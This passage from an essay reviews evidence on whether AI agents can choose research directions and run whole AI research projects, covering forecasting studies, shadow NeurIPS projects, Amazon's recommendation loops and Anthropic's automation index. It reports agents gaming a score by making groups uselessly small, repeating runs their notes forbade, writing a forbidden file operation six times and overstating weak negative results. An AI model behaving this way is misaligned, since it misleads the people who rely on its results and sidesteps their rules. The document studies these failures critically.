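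The other possible conclusion is that models could become better than any one person at choosing directions. One career contains too few outcomes to learn this from, but many careers together contain enough. If 500 researchers each finish a dozen projects a year, they produce 6,000 outcomes, and a model could learn from all of them. This would require records that include failures, and lessons from other labs would have to apply in the lab using the model. Both conclusions could be true, since a model could learn from pooled outcomes while people learn from conversation.

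The arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt experienced researchers' confidence in their own taste. Hardly anyone has finished enough projects to check it.

### How much of the judgement belongs to one lab

A good choice for one lab can be a bad one for another. The table separates what the team's choice depends on.

| What matters | In the example | Kind of knowledge | Does it move with the researcher? |
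|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | One free machine, so the code test takes 56 days | Written | No |
| Codebase | Whether a filter fits the mixing program or requires a rewrite | Discoverable | No |
| Plans | The recipe for the next large model is due in five weeks | Written, or discoverable by asking | No |
| Past failures | A colleague dropped a similar filter last year | Written if recorded, otherwise discoverable | Only as a general lesson |
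| Which small gains last | Filters have lost half their gain in large models here | Accumulated judgement | Partly |
| Which problems matter | Whether school mathematics is still worth improving | General skill and accumulated judgement | Yes |

The deadline rules out the code test, which would finish three weeks late. An agent or a brilliant researcher on her first day might recommend the test without having poor taste, simply because they didn't know the deadline. Most of the table consists of facts that an agent can get from files or by asking, so a model can make worse local choices than an experienced researcher for reasons that have little to do with judgement.

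Local history can also mislead. A veteran who remembers that "we tried more code and it hurt" is thinking of the 380, and may reject a good idea because of a mistake in the settings file. A newcomer would not have this prejudice, but might repeat a test that had failed for good reasons.

It would be hard to measure how much of a researcher's taste carries over to a new lab by following people who move, as Groysberg and his colleagues did with stock analysts. Researchers might complete only a dozen projects a year, so their success rates before and after a move would be too noisy to compare. A lab could instead ask its own staff and skilled outsiders to rank the same past proposals, whose outcomes it knows. It could then give the outsiders its budget, plans and logs, and ask them to rank the proposals again. If the outsiders caught up with the staff, the staff's advantage would have come from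 information the lab had written down.

### Predicting which of two ideas will do better

Researchers can test forecasting more objectively than any other part of taste, because an experiment eventually shows who was right. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so that they were tested under the same conditions. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the method that did better on most of them was the winner. Forecasters saw a description of each method without its results.

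Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods from before June 2024, the model's knowledge cut-off. A person who finished a dozen such comparisons a year would need 500 years to see that many. They then tested the model on 1,585 pairs that people had checked, each with at least one method published after the cut-off. An answer counted as wrong if the model chose a different winner when the order of the two descriptions was swapped.

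The trained system was right on 77 percent of the pairs. Without this training, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52 percent, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well, even with a search tool that found and summarised related papers. On a sample of 600 pairs, the search tool raised untrained GPT-4.1 from 42 to 53 percent, a much smaller gain than training gave. The gain from training is some of the best evidence for changing the weights. In the forecasting study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, records in the context window helped a great deal. However, the models in that study saw the results of earlier changes to the same set-up, while GPT-4.1 got summaries of papers on related topics. A fairer comparison would put several hundred solved pairs in a newer model's context window.

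Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 difficult pairs in their own areas of language processing. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and two thirds of them had published on the topic they judged.

| Forecaster | Pairs right, out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
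| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than chance. The system beat the best researchers by only two pairs, though Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their scores on these same pairs, which inflates their scores. With 45 pairs, the system's score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The result suggests that years in a field give people little ability to predict close contests from a short description. It doesn't show that the system has better taste than a good researcher.

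The system also predicted 33 unpublished results from experiments in which researchers had spent about 100 hours on each new idea. It got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Flipping a coin for each prediction would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

The greatest weakness of this evidence is the source of the pairs. Papers usually contain ideas that worked well enough to publish, so a model might learn to recognise the new method that a paper is promoting. Wen and colleagues checked whether the system simply preferred newer, longer or more mathematical ideas, and found at most a slight bias. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas didn't make the system prefer them. These checks don't rule out other shortcuts. The data also leave out ideas that a lab dropped after a week, which a good researcher would have avoided.

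In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used public leaderboards instead. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 10,600 pairs of methods for language tasks. It picked the better method in 77.1 percent of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5, which had no such training. The training and test pairs came from the same period and often from the same leaderboards, so the model may have succeeded partly by learning what tends to win on them.

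Outside language processing, the small model's advantage disappeared. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained versions mostly scored between 41 and 49 percent, and GPT-5 scored 46 percent. On the test set from Wen and colleagues, which covers several areas of AI, the best version scored 67.5 percent without further training. So forecasting skill learned from records carries over to some new material, but much of it is specific to the field the records came from.

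Training models to explain their forecasts before giving them had mixed results. GPT-4.1 scored 77 percent when trained only on outcomes and 48 percent when also trained on its own written reasoning. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was poor, because the untrained model was close to guessing. One version that Mule and colleagues trained to give reasons scored about 6 points lower on their main test than the version trained only on outcomes, but about 3 points higher outside language processing and 4 points higher on the test set from Wen and colleagues. Its reasons were often superficial, and it sometimes claimed that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions had no dates. If models can learn to forecast without being able to say how, that fits Lee's argument that they build implicit knowledge only in training, and such taste would be hard to pass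 on in notes.

### Whose choices should a model match?

Researchers can use a benchmark to compare two ideas, but not to choose between a project on mathematics and a project on safety. To test taste in choosing directions, they have to find another standard.

One option is citations, the number of later papers that refer to a paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to pick the one with more citations. A person judging ten pairs a day would need almost 200 years to judge them all. Training raised the accuracy of the larger of their two main models from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 81.6 percent. On papers from 2025, which came out after the training data, its accuracy rose from 71.7 to 83.1 percent. This supports the idea that a model can learn from many people's records,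 at least about what the research community will notice.

It is less clear whether that is taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) points to earlier research which found that citations reflect the fame of authors and labs more than the quality of the work. Popular topics also attract citations because many people work on them, but that may be a reason for a small lab to choose something else.

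Trehan and Chopra instead compared models' choices with those of a project's own researchers. They took 19 recent machine learning papers and gave eight models the goal and results of each, along with two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one taken from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The models each chose the authors' step both times for between 45.0 and 67.5 percent of the 80 pairs. A model that guessed at random would do so for 25 percent.

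In a pilot with ten people, who saw each pair only once, 61 percent of the choices matched the authors'. Trehan and Chopra don't compare this figure with the models' results, but one can do so by counting a model's choice that changed with the order as half a match. On that count, the model that agreed least with the authors matched them at most 59 percent of the time and the one that agreed most matched them at least 74 percent of the time, so people fall between the two. The comparison is rough because the people saw only 23 of the pairs.

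When models consistently disagreed with the authors, the models often preferred to scale up a method or test it more widely. This could be a difference in taste, or the authors may have been drawing on what they knew about their budget, their students' skills and what they had already tried, none of which was in the summary. A test like this can't distinguish poor judgement from missing local knowledge. Authors also sometimes suggest next steps they don't intend to take.

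In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The resulting benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was very confident and gave one proposal a much higher score than the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance.

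The researchers whose judgements set this standard agreed with one another on only 53 percent of comparisons, close to chance, before they discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues selected the clear cases. Discussion raised agreement only on judgements they were very confident about, from 59 to 68 percent. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field, so senior researchers might agree more. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

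Baig and colleagues also tried to teach models taste in the context window, by adding examples of the researchers' judgements to the scoring instructions. Compared with the instructions alone, the examples raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 48 to 54 percent but lowered Opus 5 from 51 to 41. With so few pairs, these changes could be chance. But the models' explanations suggest a problem, because they often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of what made a proposal good. Patel's essay-writing session went better, perhaps because he was one person with consistent preferences.

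Some of the models' errors were unrelated to experience. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, removing the question improved the models' scores by 17 points.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by agents with papers that researchers published between January and August 2026. The agents ran on six language models, could search papers from before 2026, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, including code generation. Their proposals shared ideas with the 2026 papers in the same area only about 18 percent as often as those papers shared ideas with one another, which the study used as the human level. The proposals often had the same problems and motives as the papers, but seldom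 the same method or plan.

Giving agents more information about the field didn't help much. Some got a map of crowded topics and others could read earlier agents' proposals, but this mostly changed how varied the proposals were. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap either. A proposal that no paper matched could have been a good idea that people had missed, so experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which was which. They gave the unmatched proposals the worst ratings.

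The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. A published idea has usually survived experiments and months of revision, while the agents submitted untested plans. The researchers who wrote the 2026 papers had also heard talks, seen unpublished results and started some of the work in 2025. So the gap partly reflects knowledge that spreads through a community before publication, as knowledge of the TEA laser spread through visits and phone calls. But lack of information is probably not the only problem, because experts also rated the unmatched proposals poorly.

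### Anthropic's two expectations

Anthropic says its staff take on more open-ended work as they gain experience. A new employee gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken button. Later, she gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy use, and has to choose the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The company says Claude can now work out the method when people supply the goal, but that "large performance gaps persist" in choosing the goals.

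This progression is imperfect evidence that people need experience to choose goals, because companies also give their most important decisions to people they have learned to trust, just as managers may do with central programming tasks. Still, Anthropic has reasons to present Claude as capable, so its admission of a gap is more believable than its claims of success.

In the more cautious of the two scenarios Anthropic considers, Claude never acquires good research taste. People would then spend their time choosing directions, which Anthropic says is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If choosing takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and the rest takes none, she can direct 20 times as many projects at most, because projects also need computing power and somebody has to check the results. Anthropic already reports having many more ideas than it can pursue.

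Anthropic also argues that progress in AI rarely depends on brilliant ideas and comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a moderate success rate on many cheap projects could make up for weak taste. This works less well for the largest training runs, where a lab can afford only a few attempts.

The bolder expectation is that models will eventually acquire taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. Anthropic's evidence is the rise from 51 to 64 percent in its test of next steps. The 2026 tests of choosing between projects support this less. In Baig and colleagues' test, the newest models were mostly no better than older ones, and in Zhong and colleagues' test, models from before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models did. Anthropic itself thinks that more computing power and data may not be able to produce the judgement of a great researcher,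 though it considers a general stall in progress unlikely.

The cautious outcome could lead to the bolder one. A researcher who directs 20 times as many projects sees 240 outcomes a year instead of 12, so collecting 290 takes about 15 months instead of 24 years. If agents run the projects, they can also log forecasts, failures and the reasons, which people seldom do. A lab could train a model on that record, or put the relevant part in a context window. The record would cover small projects with quick results, because running projects in parallel doesn't make a year-long outcome arrive sooner.

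## What happens when an agent is given a whole project

An agent can do every task in a project well and still get the project wrong. Suppose an agent runs the whole data mixture project by itself. It enters 0.20 in the settings file, correctly finds that the score of 380 is far below the earlier ones, and recommends dropping the idea. Each step follows from the one before, but the agent has tested the wrong mixture.

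A researcher who made the change herself might remember, when she saw the 380, that she never checked what the setting counts. Experience may therefore matter most when a task depends on the result of an earlier one. Tests of single tasks don't measure this, because someone else has prepared a correct starting point for each one.

Errors also accumulate. If a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is:

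0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If the agent notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, each step ends up right 99 percent of the time:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Whether a long project succeeds therefore depends heavily on whether the agent notices that something went wrong and goes back.

### Two research questions and six days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of agents on whole research projects. Two groups of researchers had just submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made them public. The study gave an agent the central question of each paper, and the paper's authors graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for the conference. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not have seen the findings in training or on the web, and the graders had spent months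 on the same question. Ordinary anonymous review is less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The "Personas" question was whether one can describe a language model's personality traits as directions in its weights and control the traits by changing the weights. It came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The "TabPFN" question came from a group that included researchers at the University of Toronto. TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables, such as patient records, and its predictions get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm to detect this without knowing the right answers, and explain why the alarm works for this kind of model in particular.

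Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for renting processors, its own computer and access to the open web. It could keep a research log and start copies of itself to do parts of the work. One copy acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

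Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times: to repair a fault in the scaffold, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask the agents to rewrite the papers because they were so hard to read. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, got rented machines working when they crashed, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Most of the co-authors surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

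| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | Just over a third | About 40% |

Both reviewers found a few minor results interesting. They were also impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but the projects went wrong after that.

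### Where the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as findings. Viet Nguyen of the TabPFN group called the step from a few failed attempts to a claim of impossibility "a huge leap".

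The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the new experiment that the criticism required. Over about fifteen rounds, the reviewing copy never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but listed them among minor complaints.

The agents seldom started over. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never resumed the search, and instead wrote a paper arguing that using the model's internals does not improve such an alarm.

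The agents managed their resources badly, although they could check the time and their spending at any moment. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Finally, they lost track of written instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

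These failures made one another worse. Suppose a quick test has a 20 percent chance of detecting an effect that is real. An agent that drops an idea after one failed test then loses four good ideas out of five. By the formula for the number of runs given earlier, raising that chance to 80 percent takes about six times as much data:

((1.96 + 0.84) / (1.96 − 0.84))² = 2.5² = 6.25

The agents had time and money left for larger tests. They started with their most ambitious ideas, so they rejected those first, on the weakest evidence.

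### Would an able newcomer have failed too?

The three comparisons from the opening section can help show whether the agents lacked experience or ability. Kirgis and colleagues had only two projects and no human newcomer, so the table entries are estimates of what such comparisons would show.

| Failure | Able newcomer with the same materials | More documents | Practice on similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
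| Too little evidence | A student might fail too, a published researcher probably wouldn't | Little help, since the agents had the review form and the literature | Probably helps, as it does students |
| Caveats in place of a new design | Some would do the same | Little help, since the reviews already named the faults | Unclear |
| No return to the search | Unlikely with 100 hours left | A list of known dead ends would save time | Might help |
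| Badly used budget | Unlikely | Little help, since the agents could see their budgets | Probably helps |
| Broken instructions | Unlikely | No help, since the agents had the rules | Shouldn't be necessary |

In most rows, more documents would not have helped much, because the agents already had what they needed and didn't use it well. That suggests they lacked ability, or at least general research skill, rather than months of experience in one lab. Missing local knowledge probably doesn't explain any of the five failures, because the agents worked on a fresh computer and had no lab's codebase to learn.

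For the same reason, the study can't show how much local knowledge matters in a project at a real lab. Nguyen's review gives a hint, because he wrote that he knew from his own work in the field that the internal signals the agent had tried don't work. The agent had to find that out during its first day. Papers seldom report such dead ends, so the agent could not have looked them all up. Kirgis and colleagues could measure how much this knowledge helps by running the agent again with a list of approaches the Toronto group had tried and dropped.

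The budget failure looks most like a lack of practice. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learned from text by people, who need days for work that an agent can do in hours. A single log of how long past projects took could help every copy of the model, but agents may not use it well. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and played no better after 30 attempts.

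The study's co-authors disagree about the causes. Some blame a lack of creativity or judgement, and others think the agents fixed on an early belief and couldn't let go of it. Fixing the first problem would probably require a more capable model. If the second explanation is right, a fresh copy of the agent that hadn't seen the failed attempts might do better. The agents could start such copies and used them for other jobs, but rarely to start over.

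### A second model, and the limits of the study

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to check whether a poor scaffold had held the agents back. The model reread its instructions at every turn, and whenever it stopped with budget left, a program restarted it with a new review of its paper.

The new agent made many of the same mistakes. Its experiments were too small, it contributed nothing new, and its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendix. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did better in one respect: it found a real dataset whose contents had shifted, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

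This makes the scaffold a less likely explanation, but the repeat covered only one of the two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues spent less effort tuning the second scaffold. The fault in OpenClaw may also have hurt the agents' performance. It forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent 5 times, and the agents lost some context at each restart. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two runs failed in similar ways. The run with more restarts did score lower, but a one-point difference between two runs is weak evidence that the restarts were the cause.

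The bigger limitation is that two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These biases could more easily explain a borderline rejection than scores as low as 1 and 2 out of 6. The AI reviewers also rejected the papers, but they might have rejected any paper.

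Three features of the test may have made the agents look worse than they would be in practice. The agents had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing. They had six days, while the original authors took months and used far more computing power. Opus 4.8 was also not Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the study with newer models and more papers.

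The result does fit the evidence on single tasks, where agents are strong at writing code and running experiments and weaker at deciding what results mean. It also helps explain why the agents in the weak-to-strong study did so well on an open problem. They got a score for every attempt, so they didn't need to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

### Twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations

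Kirgis and colleagues' agents started with no history, but agents at Amazon worked on the same two systems for weeks and could pass on what they had found. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments on software that recommends books. The experiments used a method from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, runs it, and keeps the change if a score improves.

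The two systems differed mainly in how much time and computing power an experiment took. System A learns to place books near one another if customers buy them one after the other. Its score is the share of purchases that appear among the six nearest books. One experiment on System A took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. System B sorts books into groups and subgroups, and one experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on a single processor.

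Both systems had a notes file that carried over from one run to the next. In System A, each new job started with the discoveries of all the previous ones. In System B, a person maintained the notes between runs, which listed known findings and rules about what not to try.

The notes did pass on some useful lessons. System B's agent found a better model design in its early runs, and later runs built on it. But the agent still repeated mistakes. The notes included a warning not to test training for 100 epochs (100 passes through the data) again, because it made the model fit its training examples too closely. The agent tried it at least six times anyway, explaining that the circumstances had changed.

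Retesting is sometimes reasonable, because an old result can stop being true when the rest of the system changes. As in the earlier experiments on agents' memory, an agent can judge whether to retest only if its notes include the evidence behind the rule. Chandran and colleagues blame the models' limited context and tendency to justify what they had already decided to do.

The computing time an agent wastes by forgetting what it has already tried depends on how long each experiment takes. Six repeats on System B took at most about five hours of computing. On System A, the agent spent roughly five experiments on ideas already recorded as failures, which comes to between 45 and 95 hours on several processors.

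Automatic checks worked better than warnings. In System A, the agent wrote the same forbidden file operation into its code six times in four attempts. Chandran and colleagues then had another model rewrite each script before it ran. On its first use, it fixed 14 faults, one of which would have left most of the processors idle for more than ten hours. Similarly, a one-line check in the program that launches experiments would have blocked the 100-epoch runs.

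### Where new directions came from

The table shows how System A's best score changed as Chandran and colleagues added to the set-up.

| Set-up | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers, four weeks of work | 3.79% |
| One agent that could change only settings and model design | 3.73% |
| One agent that could rewrite the whole script | 4.17% |
| The same, plus a model that repairs scripts before they run | 5.48% |
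| The same, plus a model that suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% |

The set-ups came one after another, so part of the rise may come simply from more experiments. The 6.90 percent is also the best result from 11 evaluation dates. The average was 6.18 percent, which is still 1.6 times the engineers' score.

The agent that wrote the scripts improved whatever approach it was using, then made little progress over several experiments. The model in the last row told it that the problem was the input data and that it should describe each book by the books customers bought with it. The score then rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent in three experiments.

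The adviser model had no more experience with Amazon's data than the agent did. It was given the record of past experiments and a different job, looking for a new approach. In this case, changing direction did not require months of work on the system. But it may have required more ability, since the adviser was Claude Opus 4.6 and the agent was the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In System B, a person chose the new directions. One, using only the content of the books, lowered the best score from 0.692 to 0.633. The next, combining content with customers' behaviour, raised it to 0.735, the best result of the project. The largest gain, from 0.348 to 0.691, came from the agent's own early search.

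Once, the agent chose a new goal without being asked. While testing something unrelated in System A, it noticed that about 83 percent of the books had no position in the system, because nobody had bought them with another book. It proposed placing them by their descriptions, and the next version covered 5.8 times as many books. Chandran and colleagues think the agent could notice the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data, so a written local fact was enough to suggest a new goal.

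None of the agents questioned whether its score was the right one. System B's agent found that it could raise the score by making its groups smaller, until many contained a single book and were useless to customers. People noticed this and added a limit and another measure. System A has a similar weakness, because its results come from past purchases, and Amazon was still testing whether real customers respond to the new recommendations.

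*MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, a loop that improved two large ranking models in production. In the first version, the agents kept 10 of 64 changes on one model, but the gains from those changes did not reliably carry over to live use, because the score gave too much weight to results that were easy to predict. People on the project noticed this and redesigned the loop. An agent could learn which test scores predict live results only if somebody gave it the live results, which arrive more slowly.

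Notes about how to do things may be more useful than notes about what to avoid. *Auto-RecSys* (2026), a system for the same kind of work, builds a playbook for each model from earlier experiments, listing the relevant files, commands that worked, hardware requirements and common failures. Its developers report that experiments became more reliable as the playbooks grew. An agent can copy a command from a playbook when it needs one, but a warning helps only if the agent remembers it when it is about to make the mistake. The comparison is only suggestive, because it relies on developers' reports about their own systems, which differ from each other.

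### What AI companies measure

AI companies have far more evidence about whole projects than outsiders do, but they publish little of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

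In the March 2026 poll of Anthropic staff mentioned earlier, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output on the same kinds of projects. If that is right, tasks that AI doesn't speed up took no more than a quarter of the staff's old working time, even if AI now does everything else instantly. Deciding what to do, checking results and talking to colleagues would all have to fit into that quarter.

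Anthropic itself suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about the question. METR made a similar criticism of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It adds that Anthropic's argument leaves out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The review concerns an earlier model than the one in the poll, but the problem with surveys is the same.

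In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which is based on work records. It rates the company's research and engineering work on a scale from Epoch AI. Raj reports the main levels in *AI is now building AI*.

| Automation level | Meaning | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement | Part of the remaining 10% or less, with AL1 and AL2 |
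| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large pieces of work under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general request, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works with no person involved | None |

The AL3 share follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. In February, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and describes it as a prototype. The company used its own models for the rating.

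The ratings call for some caution because of who made them, but how the index divides up the work matters more here. Suppose Claude does each of a project's ten tasks from a short request. Every task might count as AL4, even though a person decided which task came next, noticed that the third result looked wrong and dropped the fourth. The index could miss this person's contribution because it falls between the tasks. Decisions that people make in conversation also leave no record to rate.

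The index is therefore consistent with the failures Kirgis and colleagues found. At AL4, a person writes the request and supervises the work, and the request may contain much of the local knowledge the task requires. In the shadow projects, people set the question and graded the paper, and the agents had to make every decision in between.

Counting how often people step in comes closer to measuring those decisions. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But with more than three interventions per session, a person could still be supplying whatever the agent lacks.

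The average doesn't show why people intervened. They might have told Claude a fact about the codebase, corrected a plain mistake, or changed the direction of the work. Anthropic could sort a sample of the interventions into these three groups. Facts about the codebase could go into notes, and plain mistakes should become rarer as models improve. If most of the remaining interventions were changes of direction, Anthropic could ask able newcomers whether they would have stepped in at the same moments.
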